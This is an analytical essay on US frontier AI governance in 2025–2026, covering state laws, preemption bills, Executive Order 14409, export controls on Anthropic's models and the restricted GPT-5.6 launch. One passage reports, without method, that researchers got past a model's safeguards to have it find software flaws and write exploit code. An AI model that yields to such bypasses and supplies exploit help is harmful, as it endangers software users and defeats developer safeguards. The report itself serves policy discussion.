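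Voluntary guidance can acquire legal weight when a state law refers to it. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given companies a defence in court if they followed the latest version of NIST's framework. A federal edit to the framework could therefore have changed what companies had to do to qualify for that defence, without a vote in Colorado.

The rule on ideological bias is an odd part of a deregulatory plan because it places a new demand on frontier developers. Trump's July order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that agencies buy to be neutral and truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor pays to remove the system.

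OMB issued instructions on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies three months to update their purchasing rules. Vendors can meet much of the neutrality requirement with documents that frontier developers commonly publish, such as a usage policy and a technical description of the model. The burden may therefore be small, but there is no agreed test for neutrality, so an agency could use the vague standard against a company it disliked. At the end of 2025, vendors still did not have to supply red-teaming results, such as whether testers had got a chatbot to help with a weapon, because OMB had dropped that Biden-era requirement in April.

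The plan's threat to withhold money from states was mild compared with what came later. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funds, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. This condition makes sense for a state that wants a grant for AI tutors while banning them from its schools, but it is much harder to apply to a frontier safety law, which would rarely interfere with anything a grant pays for. The plan also stated that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but gave no example of one.

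The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the whole plan. By 27 August 2026, agencies had completed a public step on seven, partly carried out 54 and were working on nine. The center could not verify any progress on the other 33. The figures mostly reflect documents and announcements, so they are better evidence that agencies were active than that AI companies had fewer rules to follow.

### What the plan did about dangerous models

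The plan's last pages say that the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Biden's officials had also worried about these dangers. According to the plan, American companies lead in AI, so the risks in their models are a preview of what adversaries will have. The plan therefore directs the renamed testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and to look for back doors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models.

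Testing still required a company's consent, and the plan did not restore the Biden-era requirement that companies report red-team results. The centre carried out this work, including the studies of Chinese models, but the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use its findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

The provision on DNA was stricter. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is before shipping anything suspicious. A 2024 framework, which Biden's AI order had requested, required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that attest to doing this. The plan called for enforcing these checks instead of relying on attestation, and for a way for suppliers to warn each other about fraudulent customers, who could otherwise try another company after being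 turned away.

This control works whatever model a would-be attacker uses, including a Chinese model or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. It resembles the controls on laboratories and materials that Guha and colleagues had suggested. But it applies only to institutions with federal funding, so a privately funded customer could go to a supplier that does not screen.

In May 2025 Trump told his science office to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. By August 2026 the Wilson Center had found neither a government-wide replacement nor the system for sharing warnings, though it acknowledged that some work might be secret. The administration was a year late on the only measure in the plan that would have forced anyone to take precautions against biological weapons.

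The plan also acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is working out from a model's internal calculations why it produces a particular answer. Control is keeping a system from causing harm even if it does not behave as intended, and robustness is making it hard to fool with malicious inputs. The plan justified this research on military grounds, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

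The plan proposed a centre through which power companies and other infrastructure owners would share warnings about AI threats. It also called for the government's standard instructions for cyber incidents to cover failures of AI systems. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents in autumn 2026.

The plan pleasantly surprised some people who worry about catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk and often criticises the administration, titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Anthropic praised the plan's support for interpretability, testing and biosecurity, much of which it had requested in March, but also wanted the federal government to require frontier developers to be open about safety. Commerce had removed "safety" from the testing centre's name only seven weeks earlier, and some researchers had feared that the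 administration would close the centre, but the plan gave it more than a dozen tasks.

They could also support research and screening without settling the argument over regulation. Better interpretability would help companies make reliable products, militaries build dependable weapons and a future regulator test models for licensing. But the plan only recommended this work and provided no money for it, and doing it properly would have been expensive.

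A year later, in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote that leaps in hacking and autonomous abilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient. They also found that the White House had departed from the plan in its response. By then, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on government access to frontier models before release.

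### Why state laws became more important

After Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, no federal law required frontier developers to disclose the dangers of their models. California partly filled the gap in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Since January 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the largest developers have had to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

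California's act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It gives officials less advance warning than Biden's reporting rule would have, because companies do not have to file quarterly training plans. But it makes more information public, since BIS would have kept most of the companies' answers confidential. Like Biden's order, it does not require a licence.

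New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and replace the bill's main terms with ones closer to California's.

A single large state can affect the whole country, because developers generally release the same model everywhere and most leading developers are based in California. Companies that had escaped a federal reporting duty therefore still had to publish and follow safety plans. Once other states passed their own versions, developers faced the prospect of several slightly different sets of rules, with no federal law to replace them.

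Deregulation also weakened the companies' legal position against state laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (preemption). If Congress had passed a frontier AI statute, or let an agency write detailed rules under one, a developer could have argued that California's law conflicted with federal law. By removing federal rules, Trump's officials left less for state law to conflict with. They needed Congress to ban state AI laws, and members of Congress could ask for federal safety rules in return.

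### The moratorium that the Senate removed

The House first tried to block state AI laws in May 2025, when Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI, with some exceptions for laws of general application. The bill did not create a federal standard to replace them. If it had become law, frontier developers would have faced no federal or state rules written for them until 2035.

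Republicans used a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority, as long as its provisions concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting artists, then decided the exceptions were too weak. She proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

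Opposition to the moratorium was less unanimous than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once they knew they had lost. Addicting Info attributes the defeat to objections from both parties and from Republican governors, mainly about child safety and states' rights. Many of them might have accepted a ban limited to frontier models, because most laws protecting children and consumers deal with other uses of AI. Supporters later tried to add a ban to must-pass bills, including the annual defence bill, and failed each time.

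### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to achieve some of the same results without Congress. Executive Order 14365 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and gave five sets of officials something to do about state laws:

- The attorney general creates an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws that it considers onerous, and sets terms that cut states with such laws off from part of a federal broadband programme.
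- The FTC explains when a state law requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would set a uniform federal policy.

The order could not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration's lawyers seem to have accepted this, since every item on the list depends on a court, a grant condition, an agency's existing powers or Congress.

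The threat to broadband money went well beyond the Action Plan. A state could lose its share of the money left over in a $42 billion programme, after states had paid to connect homes and businesses, because of an AI law unrelated to broadband. Opponents could argue that only Congress may attach such a condition and that it must relate to the purpose of the grant. Congress had created the programme in 2021 without mentioning AI regulation. But a state does not know in advance whether it will win such a case, so the threat could discourage legislators from regulating AI even if it is unlawful.

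The instruction to the FCC is also surprising because Trump asked the agency to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models eleven months after ending Biden's reporting duty. The standard was meant to displace state requirements, and the FCC's authority over AI developers is doubtful because it regulates communications networks. Still, the order implies that one federal disclosure rule could be preferable to fifty state rules, as many supporters of frontier regulation had argued.

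The FTC had until March 2026 to issue its statement. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes as dealing with the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Section 5 forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. A company that makes its model's answers less accurate, while customers expect accuracy, may be deceiving them.
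3. A state law against discriminatory results could push a company to do this.
4. The company cannot then obey both laws, so the state law gives way.

FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a law that is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Governor Jared Polis had signed a replacement for that act seven weeks earlier.

Step 4 is the weakest. A company could perhaps comply with both laws by telling customers that it had adjusted the model, since nobody would then be deceived. The draft allows for disclaimers, but EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued in its comments that these would worsen the proposal's free-speech problems. It also argued that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left alone. Courts decide for themselves whether federal law preempts a state law, and a policy statement is only the agency's opinion.

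The theory would also do little for frontier developers even if it were right. California's frontier law requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, not to change a model's answers. To challenge that law, the Justice Department would need a different argument. It could argue that compulsory publication violates the First Amendment, or that California is regulating commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made the second argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms.

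### The cases against Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. Its first target was the Colorado law that required companies to manage the risk of discrimination when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI sued in April, and the department joined the case, arguing that a company could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to Addicting Info, the federal government had never before tried to overturn a state AI law.

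Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, before any judge had ruled on this argument. From January 2027 companies will have to tell people when AI plays a material part in an important decision about them, explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. EPIC complained that Colorado had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The new law still gives rejected job applicants a right to know about the AI used, which OMB no longer requires federal agencies to give benefit claimants.

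Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but businesses had criticised the law since 2024 and Colorado had already delayed it, so legislators might have weakened it even without the lawsuit. The case shows that the task force can get results without winning a judgment, because a state may prefer to amend a disputed law than defend it for years.

The Justice Department lost the first round in Minnesota, where a new state law bans AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary photographs into realistic nude images. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July 2026 on free-speech grounds, and the department filed in support of the company the following month (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case was a strange choice because the Action Plan had praised a federal law against sexual deepfakes, which Trump had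 signed.

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), his main reasons were that xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Frank also noted that legislators had passed the ban "democratically and nearly unanimously" to deal with a harm that xAI did not dispute (quoted in Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day.

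Because the judge relied so heavily on the delay, his ruling is little guide to how other state AI laws would fare. Neither this case nor Colorado's concerned catastrophic risk, and neither settles whether a state may require frontier developers to disclose their safety plans.

### Preemption proposals in Congress

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress set a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states in charge of child protection, zoning, public services and their own purchases of AI. These exceptions addressed several of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium. The White House also made recommendations on data centres, censorship and worker training. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

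On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would undergo an audit twice a year. The draft would also write several existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

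This offer was very different from the 2025 moratorium. It lasted three years instead of ten, covered how companies develop models rather than every use of AI, and came with federal duties. A developer that wanted relief from California's law would have had to accept closer inspection than that law requires.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For people with that concern, the value of the bargain depended on the audits, but a company could have ignored its auditor's advice, and no state could have passed a law to stop it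 for three years.

Obernolte and Trahan also introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws to AI, regulate businesses that use it and protect minors. California's frontier law covers two of the three areas, but the word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill would override laws already in force. Licensing is not one of the three areas, so states might still be able to require it, though a licence based on an outside audit would probably be barred.

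By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed any of these proposals, and Democrats were about to take control of the House in January. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill that would turn its preemption into a floor. Broadband Breakfast explains that the federal law would then override only state laws that are less protective. The outline leaves room for dispute over who decides which law is more protective, which could be unclear because a state might require more audits but fewer incident reports than the federal law. If Congress adopted a floor, California could keep its law and tighten it, and developers would still face different rules in different states.

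## Government review of frontier models before release in 2026

The Trump administration ended the reporting duty on its first day and left release decisions to developers in its Action Plan. Its officials changed course after Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. In June 2026 the administration forced a frontier model off the market, which Biden's officials had never done. Two weeks later it persuaded a second company to keep a new model from the general public while government scientists tested it.

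### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, in April 2026 and said it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers do not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. OpenAI soon offered a similar model through its own programme, Daybreak. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the two programmes showed that companies, not the government, were driving national policy on AI and hacking.

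Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licence for AI models similar to the approval that new medicines need. The idea was close to the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues had described in 2023. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, and the draft order did not include it.

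The White House planned to have Trump sign that order on 21 May, in front of executives from leading AI and cybersecurity companies, but cancelled the signing at the last minute. Trump and his senior advisers had doubts about the text, and technology executives opposed it. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and compulsory the programme should be.

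Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. CSIS compared it with a leaked copy of the earlier draft and found one notable change, which was that the government would get a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Review was already voluntary in the earlier draft, so the executives' opposition seems to have shortened the review rather than prevented a licensing requirement.

### How section 3 works

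Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. Agencies develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
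3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

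The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not to the public. Trump set no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. He gave officials no instructions for what to do if a model alarms them. They can tell the developer about their concerns, but section 3 does not let them refuse a release.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not forbid them to use a different law. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

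Much of the rest of the order is about defence. For example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share software flaws that AI has found and decide which to repair first. CSIS questioned the choice of the Treasury, because most of the government's technical expertise on hacking is elsewhere. It also said that the White House chief of staff's formal role in section 3 suggested politics might count for more than expertise.

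### Comparison with the Biden order

Both presidents wanted to know about dangerous models early, but neither order let officials block one. The orders differ in most other respects.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Performance on a classified test of hacking ability |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and escape from human control | Cyberattacks |
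| Developer's duty | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | None; the developer may offer access to the model |
| Secrecy | Public threshold, confidential answers | Classified test |
| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency |

Trump's trigger avoids Omaar's objection that training compute does not measure what a model can do. A classified test is also harder for developers to prepare for. But developers have to ask the government whether a model has passed a secret threshold, whereas they can calculate training compute themselves in advance. The trigger would also miss some dangerous models, such as one that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any single trigger should serve only as a first screen, followed by tests for several dangerous abilities.

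Biden's order placed stricter obligations on developers, but officials could learn more about a model under Trump's. A company that agrees to take part gives the government the model itself, not just its own test results, and government scientists can run any tests they choose. The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. It also notes that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers, a risk that the Biden reporting rule shared.

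CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because the main American developers had already agreed to let CAISI, the renamed testing centre, examine their models before release. On this reading, the order mostly extended an existing arrangement to more agencies. That was reasonable given the order's text, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department took action that the text did not provide for.

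### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to its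 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The letter did not explain the concern in detail, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

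If that account is right, Commerce withdrew a model for something customers could also do with models still on sale. But it comes from the company with the most to lose, and officials did not publish their own technical case.

Commerce ended the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5* puts the number of partners at more than 100 American institutions. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

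By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, which makes the original order harder to understand.

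Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work. It is unclear whether Lutnick had made any of them a condition of lifting the controls.

Section 3 of Trump's order involves at least half a dozen offices, but the Commerce Department did not need any of them to act against Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

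Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department since February. Steptoe reported that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery". Officials soon also intervened with OpenAI, which is evidence against punishment being the only motive, though they treated OpenAI much more gently.

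### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used it to cover citizens of every foreign country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

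It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's country. But Fable's users run it remotely and never receive its weights or code, and Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use was not an export. In 2016 it added that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

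According to the essay, Commerce might reply that giving someone access to a model also gives away some of the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this to its models.

The essay says this argument does not fit how the rules treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export under the same rule, even though a skilled programmer can slowly work back from it to something like its source code. If that risk does not make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology. The essay calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over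 remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Commerce acted against Anthropic. In late June two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the president's science adviser's, asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

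OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of three versions, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself.

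OpenAI agreed to the request and opened the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June. Steptoe reported that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process the "long-term default", but said it was cooperating because this was the quickest way to a wider release.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said the officials involved were Lutnick, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them.

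On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official disputed the source's wording in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also claimed that Trump's order bars mandatory licensing, which goes further than the disclaimer in section 3.

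A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding which organisations would get early access to future models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners, and under Trump's order the companies and the government were supposed to choose them together. A White House official again denied that the government was approving releases.

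### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, used *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) to list what outsiders could not find out. The unknowns included which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

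Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not justify hiding how long a review may last or how a company can challenge the result.

The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are large, while officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Andreessen and Horowitz had opposed licensing, arguing that it would protect incumbents, but a small company could at least read the requirements of a licensing law.

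The administration was more open about its next agreement. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump posted online the same day, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe. According to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), the companies promised four layers of control:

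- controls and monitoring to stop models from breaking into computer systems in ways nobody intended
- an internal team that keeps those controls working and fixes problems
- an independent outside body that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company corrects what the others find

None of these layers gives the government a role in a release. The accord resembles the commitments that companies made to Biden in July 2023, although the outside assessment and the board committee are new. Like them, it has no penalty for a company that breaks its word. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations"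 later.

Trump also said that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

### The case that this is licensing

Conner makes the argument most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Companies comply out of fear. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce shut down its main competitor's best models, and it had good reason to expect the same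 treatment if it refused.

Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president controlling releases in secret, without authority from Congress, when that president has a record of punishing opponents. In his hypothetical worst case, the White House gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other.

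The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, reached a similar conclusion earlier. Its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. Mowshowitz, who had liked much of the Action Plan, wrote of "our new ad hoc licensing regime". Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico it was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

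Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as "essentially a licensing regime" even after Commerce had lifted the controls on Anthropic. People with very different politics agree on this charge, so it is probably not only partisan. But they were mostly reacting to the same two events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

### The case that it is not

The administration's defenders can point to the order, which is entirely voluntary and expressly creates no licensing requirement. Considering the order alone, CSIS called it "light-touch" and saw it as a victory for those in the White House who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

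Trump's order invokes no statute that could support a permit system, so the courts would quickly stop officials who tried to enforce one, according to an article in Just Security. A company could therefore release a model without showing it to anyone, and the government would have no general law under which to punish it.

This argument is right about the law, but a company could win a lawsuit against the government and still lose more money than it would have by cooperating. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers earn most of their profit on a model in the first few months, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. If that period lasts three months, the 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited release would be a seventh of it.

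### Testing both cases against the definition

Licensing requires both a binding rule and prior government permission, and the events of 2026 meet those two conditions to very different degrees.

| Event | Binding rule? | Permission needed? | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 3 of Trump's order | No | No | Voluntary testing |
| Controls on Fable and Mythos, 12–30 June | Yes | Yes, for foreign users | An export licence for two models |
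| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | No | Not formally | De facto licensing, if OpenAI could not refuse |
| August framework | Described as voluntary | Unknown | Unclear until someone publishes it |
| September accord | No | No | Voluntary commitments |

The controls on Anthropic were licensing in the strict sense, because Lutnick's letter required a licence and breaking export law is a crime. The requirement formally covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its American customers, so for 18 days it worked as a ban on general release. It applied to one company and two models, and its legal basis was weak. It was still stronger than anything Biden's officials had applied to a frontier developer, because they never enforced their own export licence requirement for model weights.

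GPT-5.6 is the harder case, because the answer depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI seems to have had little choice. Commerce had just shown what it could do, and Lutnick told Altman he wanted to be sure all the relevant agencies had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios' source. OpenAI also complained about the arrangement while complying with it.

However, there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI may also have valued the government's endorsement. Altman told CNBC that a company with a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

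On balance, "de facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened to OpenAI in June and July, but it is less certain that the United States has had a general system of that kind since then. A general system would be more plausible if a company suffered for refusing a review, or if a published framework set consequences for refusing. It would be less plausible if a company refused and released its model without trouble.

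The arrangement also lacked most of the protections a licensing law would normally provide. The December 2024 bill from Romney's group, for example, would have set a deadline for the review and let developers appeal. Anthropic got a letter without a detailed explanation and had an hour and a half to act on it. OpenAI went through a prior approval process with no written rules in 2026, a year after Altman told the Senate that such a process would be disastrous.

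### What Congress could add

Several critics of the administration's methods want the government to have the power it used. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner proposed that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

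He named two bills from the summer of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of this. The stalled Senate draft on blocking unsafe models came closer to creating a formal power over releases.

Such a law would settle the dispute over whether the government has the authority to stop a release. It would also give future presidents a power that no American president has clearly had. A president who evaded the safeguards could use it for favouritism or retaliation, which are Conner's own worries.
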